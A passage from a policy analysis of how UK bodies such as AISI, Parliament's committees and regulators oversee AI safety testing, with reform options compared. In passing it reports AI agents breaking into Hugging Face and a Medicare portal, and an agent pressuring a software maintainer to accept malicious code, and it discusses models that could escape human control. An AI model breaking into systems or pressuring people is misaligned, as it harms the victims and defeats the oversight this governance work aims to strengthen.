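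In practice Byrne's committee has taken the lead. On 13 October it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then current representatives of four AI companies, and finally AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Byrne said afterwards that officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act. The committee has a formal connection to AISI through Kanishka Narayan, who is a minister in both the business department and the Cabinet Office.

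This works for now, but it depends on Byrne's interest in the subject. According to its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's remit is to examine "the expenditure, administration, and policy" of the business department and its public bodies. No rule obliges the committee to call AISI again if the next chair cares more about steel.

Ministers can also answer a committee without telling it much. Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation, having evidently heard that Narayan had written to cabinet colleagues about it. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not. He said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and enclosed an article he had published in The Times, from which the committee could have learned about as much.

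Onwurah asked more specific questions in a letter that the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what companies had to report after an incident like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough. In a statement to MPs three days later, Narayan covered the incidents and the government's cyber security plans but addressed neither question.

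MPs also lack a standard for judging the answers. The first of the ten gaps Byrne's committee identified is that the government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. If AISI's staff think a model has a 1% chance of giving serious help to an attacker, and ministers do nothing, a committee can't easily say whether the ministers failed.

The committee that scrutinises the culture department, the ICO's new sponsor, is the natural choice to question the ICO. An earlier version of that committee questioned John Edwards in 2021, before he became Information Commissioner. The Joint Committee on Human Rights can also question the ICO, because its remit covers all of government, and it did so during its AI inquiry.

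Ministers' own arrangements also had a gap. In early September Burnham cut the number of cabinet committees from 12 to seven and abolished the one for digital and technology matters. According to Research Agenda, this left no committee with a specific brief for science or technology, and he did not announce the new committee on AI until the end of November.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to one person, Andy Burnham, to warn him how quickly AI was advancing. It was perhaps their most important warning of the year. The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other committees and questions the Prime Minister several times a year. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript.

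Burnham read out two passages. In one, the directors said companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. In the other, they said they believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the directors say there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be enough for substantially more capable systems.

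The Prime Minister's office published de Zoete and Burnikell's four-page letter that afternoon. That evening it published Burnham's (2026) two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*.

Publication lets people check what the directors wrote. The Straits Times, for example, reported them as saying that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's comment between the two quotations. The directors' quoted words on the same point are much more cautious.

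In Bovens's terms, however, the letter was more advice than an account of AISI's conduct. The passages Burnham read out concern the technology, and a committee would have to ask separately which models AISI had failed to see or which tests had gone badly. Burnham also decided whether MPs would see the letter. No law required AISI to send it to Parliament, and if a journalist had requested it, the Cabinet Office could have argued that it was advice on unfinished policy.

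He also had good reason to release it. He had said in September that he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 in 2027, and a warning from the government's own experts supported that plan. A letter saying that the government had just bought an unsafe system would be a harder test of his openness.

Burnham gave the committee four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification, and use for the public good. On transparency, he said developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. On verification, he suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. He did not say what AISI itself should have to publish, or who would check the experts' work.

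### Findings that depend on goodwill

AISI depends on developers, so its managers have a reason not to embarrass them. A developer could agree to testing only if the results stay private, or be slower to share its next model after a critical report.

Parliament has already faced one form of this problem. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit the year before. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee called on the next government to name the developers that had refused. AISI could have named them itself, but naming a company is a poor way to persuade it to cooperate. Similarly, in September 2026 the public learned from newspapers, not from AISI, that Anthropic had not shared Mythos 5.1 and that the White House had asked companies to hold back new models.

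AISI publishes some critical results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit its testers with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But outsiders can't tell from that total how serious the vulnerabilities were, or how many the developers had fixed before people started using the models.

METR, an independent evaluator that also relies on companies' cooperation, had a similar difficulty in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Byrne raised the redactions with the Prime Minister. METR had at least told its readers about them, but AISI has no legal duty to disclose even that evidence has been withheld.

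The Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, suggests that the pressure on testers can be dangerous. The public inquiry criticised a body that certified building products for being too willing to accommodate its customers, the manufacturers. AISI is in a better position because taxpayers fund it, so a developer can refuse it access but cannot cut its income.

### A tester inside the government

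The Cabinet Office houses AISI and also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, which it has described as urgent. The ministers who receive AISI's reports on the dangers of AI therefore also want departments to use more of it quickly.

Suppose a department plans to launch an AI assistant for people who claim benefits. Three weeks before launch, AISI's testers discover that a stranger could trick the underlying model into revealing claimants' bank details. Ministers could delay the launch, which is an advantage of having the testers inside government. They could also decide the risk was small and go ahead, and the public might never hear about the finding.

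That does not mean a minister has ever suppressed a finding. Civil service rules require officials to give honest advice, and AISI's directors gave Burnham an uncomfortable message in November. But if ministers did suppress a finding, outsiders would have few ways to find out. The ICO could step in over the bank details, and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, could examine the purchase. Neither would necessarily know that AISI had given a warning.

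The government may also want AISI to do more of this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that it help set the requirements for firms that check AI in critical services, partly to support government purchasing. That would make good use of its expertise, but if a system later failed, AISI would be investigating a check it had helped design.

People also move between government and the companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In her letter to Narayan, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government had assessed it. ARIA is separate from AISI, and withdrawing from particular decisions is sometimes enough to manage a conflict. But her questions would apply equally to a tester who hoped to work for a developer next year. Such hopes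 must be fairly common, because few other employers need the same skills.

### When each body can point to another

Bovens discussed what political scientists call the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Whoever holds an organisation to account can blame the organisation as a whole, its head, all of its members equally, or each person for their own part. These approaches are difficult to apply within one organisation and harder across several.

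Suppose AISI's staff notice during a hacking test that a model ranks women's CVs below men's, but leave this out of their report because bias is outside their remit. Two years later, a tribunal finds that a supermarket using the model has discriminated against women. AISI says discrimination was a matter for the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The commission says nobody told it. The developer says AISI tested the model and raised no objection, and the Cabinet Office says it inherited AISI and its remit from another department. All of these statements are true, but they don't establish who should have warned the women.

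In such a case the tribunal could hold the supermarket to account, because the supermarket made the decisions about the women. But only the Prime Minister is responsible for all the ministers involved, and he is unlikely to give much time to a single case about job applications.

The three regulators who relied on one another at the human rights committee's hearing showed a mild version of this, although none was there to answer for a particular failure. The Grenfell Tower fire is a much clearer example, though it did not involve AI. Richard Millett, the inquiry's lead lawyer, called the companies' opening statements a "merry-go-round of buck-passing" because nearly all of the companies blamed somebody else. In its 2024 final report, the inquiry also criticised the way governments had divided responsibility for building safety among several departments and other bodies.

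### Secrecy about the American framework

In Britain, most of the secrecy concerns AISI's findings. The American government also keeps its testing rules secret. As of September, the White House had still not published its framework for testing new models, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

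Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew exactly what was in the classified hacking test could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the administration could publish the deadlines, the officials responsible and the way to challenge a decision without revealing any test questions. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. If one developer waits six weeks for approval and its rival waits two, the reason might be a difference between the models or the rival's better relationship with the White House.

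Journalists and campaigners can sue under the American Freedom of Information Act, and the government then has to justify withholding the records to a judge. However, the Act exempts properly classified information and does not cover the president's closest advisers. Congress's intelligence committees could demand to see the classified test in private, since they already oversee the NSA, whose director decides which models qualify.

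Britain is more open, at least about methods, since AISI gives away much of its testing software. But British ministers have less to keep secret, because they cannot block a model's release.

### The case for secrecy, and scrutiny behind closed doors

A tester who finds a reliable way to make a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus should not publish the method. Even a general description could help an attacker if the developer hasn't yet fixed the problem. Publishing test questions can also ruin the test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. Developers would probably stop cooperating if they expected AISI reports to reveal their trade secrets.

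These arguments justify withholding the details of a finding, but not everything about a test. AISI could publish which models it tested before release, how many days it had for each, and whether the developer fixed the serious problems. None of this information would help anyone grow a virus. A developer might still object to being named, particularly if it had not fixed the problems.

Security researchers often report a flaw privately to the software's maker, commonly allow 90 days for a repair, and then publish the flaw even if it remains unfixed. AISI could do the same for many weaknesses in safeguards, although it might never be safe to publish a finding about biological weapons.

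Parliament already has a suitable kind of forum for findings that have to stay secret, the Intelligence and Security Committee. Its nine members come from both Houses and oversee MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. They question officials in private, read classified documents and publish reports with asterisks in place of removed text. The 2013 law that governs the committee lets it examine other government security work by agreement with the Prime Minister, so Burnham could probably add AISI without new legislation.

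AISI's directors could then tell the committee which companies had refused access, which findings AISI had kept private, and where they had disagreed with a developer or a minister. Committee members could ask for the evidence and warn the Prime Minister if they thought a danger was going unaddressed. They would need technical advisers who did not work for AISI or the companies, because few politicians can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

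Closed scrutiny has weaknesses of its own. Ministers can withhold some material from the committee, and the Prime Minister can keep parts of its reports from the public. In 2025 the committee's members complained that their staff came under the Cabinet Office, which they help to oversee. The Cabinet Office has since taken over AISI. Voters also have to trust that the committee asked good questions in private.

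A committee of this kind would do little for someone who had been harmed. Someone who believes MI5 has spied on them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret evidence and award compensation. The software maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to pressure in July lost nothing, but if the malicious code had got through and ruined the project, they would have had to sue the Cabinet Office in the ordinary courts.

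## Ways to link the bodies or redraw their remits

A committee that questions AISI in private could learn what its staff knew about a fault, but usually only afterwards. It would be better if the finding reached a regulator in time to act on it. The government could make that more likely by getting existing bodies to share more of what they know, which would be cheap and could start within months. It could instead create a regulator that can keep AI products off the market, but that would be expensive and require an Act of Parliament.

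### The regulators' forum

The ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority and Ofcom founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined a year later. The forum has no legal powers. Its members plan joint projects and share information about companies that several of them deal with. In 2024 they also piloted an advice service that gave a firm one informal answer when its product raised questions for more than one regulator.

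Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that his staff talk to the ICO "very regularly" and share an office with it. Their contact with the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) is looser, and Breeze described the forum members' work on fairness in AI as "a one-off project". The forum connects four fairly well-funded regulators, but neither the EHRC nor AISI, which has the government's best testers, is a member.

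Many other regulators are also outside it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI. Holmes complains in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that so many regulators, none of them expert in AI, "look like no competent regulator at all".

Ministers could ask the forum to admit AISI and the EHRC, which would not require legislation. This would mostly help with harms that each body expects another to handle. If a chatbot persuaded a depressed man to stop taking his medicine, the members could agree within a week on which of them should lead, but they could not give that body powers it lacked.

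Membership also takes staff time, which the EHRC is short of. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that the government had said it would discuss regulators' future needs with them before the spending review, but had not done so with the EHRC.

Some reformers want to put a single body in charge of the forum. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* recommends a central AI body, set up by law, that would convene the regulators and look for gaps between their remits. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, describes a similar AI Authority, which he has been trying to create since 2023 through his own bill in the House of Lords. One advantage over a committee of equals is that MPs could hold the authority responsible for missing a gap, because finding gaps would be its job.

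### Passing on AISI's test results

It is unclear whether AISI gives its test results to the ICO or any other regulator. In AISI's founding paper, DSIT planned voluntary channels for exchanging information with policymakers, companies and others. But in 2026 the ICO had to ask AISI about recent tests of AI agents, just as it asked the developers, which suggests that it does not receive the results automatically.

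The main worry is that developers would show AISI less if its staff passed everything on to a body that can fine them. Britain has dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre helps companies that hackers have attacked, while the ICO can fine the same companies for failing to protect people's data. In a memorandum the two bodies signed in September 2023, the centre promised not to give the ICO anything a company had shared in confidence unless the company agreed. The ICO agreed to consider reducing fines for companies that had worked with the centre.

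AISI and the ICO could copy this arrangement, but it would not be quite enough. Unlike a hacked company, which is partly a victim, a developer whose model reveals home addresses is closer to being the cause of the problem, and it could withhold its consent indefinitely. It would help if AISI gave the developer 30 days to fix the leak and then told the ICO, with or without the developer's consent. Some developers might still share less with AISI.

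Sending information the other way carries much less risk. The ICO could tell AISI every few months what kinds of complaints it receives, without naming people or companies, and AISI's testers could look for the same faults in new models.

### A duty to consult

Authorities in the EU have a firmer rule, which comes from a case about Facebook. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook (now Meta) to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites unless they freely agreed. It said the company was abusing its dominant position, partly because this use of data broke the GDPR. Meta challenged the order in court, and the German judges asked the EU Court of Justice whether a competition authority could apply data protection law.

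In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court ruled that it could, if it needed to do so to decide a competition case. But it must follow certain steps:

1. The competition authority checks whether a data protection authority or a court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot contradict that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
2. If nobody has ruled, if the ruling is unclear, or if a data protection authority is already investigating, the competition authority consults that authority. It may have to wait for a decision.
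3. The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time.
4. If it does not reply, or does not object, the competition authority can go ahead.

The ruling came after Britain left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, but Parliament could create a similar duty. Suppose the EHRC was investigating the supermarket's recruitment tool and suspected that the software firm had also misused applicants' data. Under such a duty, the EHRC would have to consult the ICO before relying on that point, and the ICO would have to answer. The supermarket would be less likely to get contradictory orders, and the ICO could not delay the case by failing to reply.

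This duty begins only when an authority has opened a case, so it does not cover harms that nobody is investigating. It would also rarely affect AISI, which makes no legal decisions. Parliament could therefore add a duty to report. An AISI tester who noticed biased CV scores during a hacking test would have to tell the EHRC, even though bias is outside AISI's remit. That would go further than Article 77 of the EU AI Act, which helps an equality body only once that body knows about a system.

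### Lending AISI's testers to regulators

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2024 that AISI's testing should serve all regulators. Regulators that understand products such as medical chatbots and recruitment tools often have no staff who can test them. Under the proposal, AISI's engineers would run tests to help regulators answer the legal questions they set.

The EHRC can investigate but has little money for testers, so it could gain a lot from this. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a Home Office report on the face recognition software used with the police national database, which found false matches of up to 9.9% for black women. That figure could only have come from testing the software on many faces, not from one woman's complaint.

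The ICO's new power to require technical reports could force some cooperation from developers. According to William Malcolm, a third party would write the report and the company would pay for it. If AISI's testers wrote it, the ICO would have both the legal power and the expertise. But a developer that had faced AISI's staff in an enforcement case might be less willing to show them an unreleased model later.

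A separate team with the same software and training would therefore be safer. The National Physical Laboratory could employ the team, since the laboratory already works with AISI on measurement. This would also spare AISI's staff from judging systems that their own ministers had promoted.

A small team could run only a few tests a year for each regulator. If each test took three weeks, ten testers working in pairs for 48 weeks a year could finish 80 tests, or about six for each of 13 regulators. That might be enough to examine the most popular recruitment tools, but not the settings that each employer chooses. Someone would also have to decide which requests came first, and the EHRC could easily end up waiting behind the regulators of hospitals and banks. A quota for each regulator would be crude but would prevent that.

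The plan needs money more than legislation. If AISI's own staff did the work, a minister would have to relax the 2025 instruction on bias. Either way, the regulators would gain expertise but no new powers, so an app that makes sexual images might still fall outside Ofcom's remit, however well somebody had tested it.

### A frontier regulator separate from AISI

Better cooperation and more testers would still not let anyone in Britain stop the release of a dangerous model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to fix this, along with the other nine gaps in its *Guardrails for growth* report. If ministers closed all ten, the system would work roughly like this:

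- The government would define which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
- During training and internal use, a developer would have to keep its model contained, and the law would protect staff who reported problems.
- Before release, officials would have a right to test the model, and the developer would have to show evidence of its safety for independent experts to check.
- If a developer planned to let anyone download the model, stronger safeguards would apply.
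- After release, developers would have to report serious incidents, the authorities could restrict or halt the model, and people it had harmed would have a way to get redress.

The committee considers such new powers only one of five approaches that may be necessary. The others are a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. A general duty would be useful because MPs can't list every danger in advance. British workplace safety law already imposes one on employers, who must protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, even from hazards that no regulation mentions.

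The new powers could go to AISI or to a separate body. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making AISI an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. This would keep the experts and the powers together and would save time because AISI already has its staff. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that the voluntary cooperation behind AISI's work needs protecting, which favours a separate body.

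Aviation offers a model for separating investigation from regulation. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence after a crash, but it investigates to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. Under a similar arrangement, AISI would have a legal right to test models and would report its findings, and a frontier regulator would decide what the developer must do. The regulator would need enough of its own experts to understand those findings, so it would compete with AISI for already scarce staff.

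The bigger problem is that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, as the committee acknowledges. A British regulator could threaten to keep a model off the British market, but it could not inspect a data centre in California. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was running inside OpenAI, where a British rule on internal use would have been hard to enforce. This is presumably one reason the committee also wants a convention, which it hopes to see in 2027, when Britain leads the G20.

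A frontier regulator would also do little for the supermarket's applicants if its recruitment tool ran on an older model. The committee's digital rights framework might help them, since it is meant to provide protections and remedies. But an applicant who does not know that software rejected her cannot enforce those rights herself, so somebody else would have to.

### A rights regulator for the whole supply chain

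The Joint Committee on Human Rights starts from the people whom AI affects. It wants an AI Bill that would cover systems of every kind, with heavier duties where the risk to rights is greater:

- The law would ban some uses outright, after a public consultation on the details.
- Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.
- Each company in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the final user, would have to look for unacceptable risks to rights, and more so if it had more influence over them.
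- Organisations would have to tell people when they used AI in ways that could affect them significantly.
- A single independent body would write codes of practice, monitor harms, take people's concerns and punish companies that broke the rules.

In the supermarket case, the developer and the software firm would have to check the tool for bias before it reached the supermarket. The supermarket would have to tell applicants about the tool, and the rejected woman would know where to complain.

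Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on for work because the company's face recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. He struggled to find any remedy short of going to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's help. A central contact point would have given him someone to ring, though it would not have fixed the software.

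The committee's proposed bans also extend well into AISI's remit. They would cover very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to "evade effective human control" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). To enforce that, the rights regulator would need people who can judge whether a model might escape control, and most of those people work at AISI or for the developers.

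Prior approval would be expensive. If companies submitted 2,000 high-risk systems a year and each review took ten working days, the regulator would need about 90 reviewers working 220 days a year, almost as many people as AISI has technical staff. If half of the systems changed enough within the year to need a second review, it would need about 136. Reviewers would also miss any bias that comes from the supermarket's own cut-off, which they might never see.

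Critics of a single AI regulator have long objected that it would overlap with existing ones. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethics, concluded that overlap was inevitable, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*. It wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to look for gaps and advise the regulators instead, but the centre never gained the independence it needed.

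The objection is fair, but it does not rule out the proposal. The ICO and the new body would both have an interest in automated hiring decisions, so Parliament would have to specify which of them decides, or at least impose a duty to consult like the one in the Meta case. Breeze said that Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate to it where it had the expertise. Malcolm wanted any oversight body to be independent.

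A lighter version would leave the existing regulators in charge and give them all a legal duty to apply the same principles to AI. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records a peer arguing for a short law of this kind. He did not want a repeat of the Online Safety Act, with people "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time". Such a law would avoid setting up a new body but would not give the EHRC any more testers.

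### One new regulator or two

If the government accepted both committees' proposals as they stand, the result could be one regulator or two. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants one body to oversee all AI, and Parliament could also give that body the powers over frontier models. Or it could set up separate regulators for frontier models and for rights. The table compares what each of the two would cover.

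| Harm | Frontier regulator | Rights regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A new model helps criminals attack a hospital | Yes | Partly, if a ban or prior approval applied to the model |
| An agent escapes during a developer's internal tests | Yes in Britain, but hard to enforce abroad | Partly, with the same difficulty abroad |
| A recruitment tool on an older model marks women down | No | Yes |
| An app makes sexual images of real people | Only if it uses a very advanced model | Yes |
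| Someone strips the safeguards from a downloaded model at home | Only through checks before release | Only through checks before release |
| A public body stops benefits because ordinary software matched the wrong records | No | Probably not |

The two bodies would overlap most on powerful models that could escape human control. That overlap may be worthwhile, because a mistake there could be disastrous and two bodies with separate sources of information would catch more mistakes than one. They would not overlap on biased hiring, because a frontier regulator would have no reason to examine it.

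A single regulator would save developers from dealing with two bodies, but it could repeat the mistake of the Financial Services Authority, which neglected rare dangers while it handled everyday complaints. An AI regulator could also neglect everyday complaints if ministers cared mostly about catastrophe. Separate budgets for the two kinds of work would reduce both risks, and Parliament could write them into law.

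Neither regulator would deal well with harm from ordinary software. A woman whose benefits stop because of a wrong travel record is harmed just as much if the program is too simple to count as AI. Data protection and equality law would still apply to her case, which is a good reason to fund the existing authorities even if Parliament creates a new one.

### The government's answer

The government has not yet accepted either committee's plan. The two-month deadline for replying to the human rights committee passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Privacy International and others have written to the Prime Minister to complain. The business committee published its report on 18 November, so a reply would normally come by mid-January 2027.

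Ministers were once keener on legislation. In its reply to an earlier committee, the Labour government agreed that AI needed its own law and said it would soon consult on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Ministers could not then have closed the institute simply by announcing it, although the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary role.

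By autumn 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, was saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans). He said the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

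John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on material without permission risks a civil claim from its owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument is also irrelevant to most people in Britain, because the models they use come from abroad.

The government has turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services from attack. Narayan (2026) told MPs on 12 October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that Britain could not rely on AI companies alone to assess and manage their own risks. The Cabinet Office said the same day that it would explore using the bill to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI that escapes human oversight, and would look at how companies could report near misses.

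The amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and to prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a much broader power, under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. The rules could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre used its model, because the developer might then count as a critical supplier.

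The two descriptions are compatible, since a minister could use a broad power for a narrow purpose. But that leaves a lot to secondary legislation, which MPs can usually approve or reject but not amend. Smith objects that the government added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, with probably one day for scrutiny. This objection is serious because the power is so wide. But both committees also want flexible rules, so their plans would have to leave some of the detail until later too.

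Smith also objects that regulation may delay British access to the best models, on which the country depends. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law when companies made those decisions, so other laws or commercial reasons must explain its 7%. The EU's higher figure is a better warning of how a new regulator might affect access.

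If the clause works as Smith describes, it would partly close the gaps on access and testing, at least for models that essential services use. It would not help the supermarket's applicants, because recruitment is not an essential service. The bill could still give a rights authority more security work, because the ICO already enforces the cyber rules for cloud services and search engines and would also oversee many IT contractors.

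The options would also take very different amounts of time. The government announced the split of the Financial Services Authority in June 2010, and the new regulators opened almost three years later. The Online Safety Act took more than four years to go from policy paper to law, and Ofcom could not enforce its first safety duties until 2025. A new AI regulator would probably not start work much faster, but a short Act could give AISI a right of access sooner.

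In the table below, 0 means little change from the present and 3 means a large improvement. The scores are rough judgements based on the assumption that ministers fully fund each option.

| Option | Coverage | Accountability | Expertise | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider forum and agreements to share information | 1 | 0 | 1 | Months |
| Legal duties to consult and to report findings | 1 | 2 | 1 | One to two years |
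| Testers who serve all regulators | 2 | 1 | 3 | About a year |
| AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 1 | 1 | 1 | A year or more, for the detailed rules |
| Frontier regulator separate from AISI | 2 | 2 | 2 | About three years |
| Rights regulator for the whole supply chain | 3 | 3 | 1 | Three years or more |
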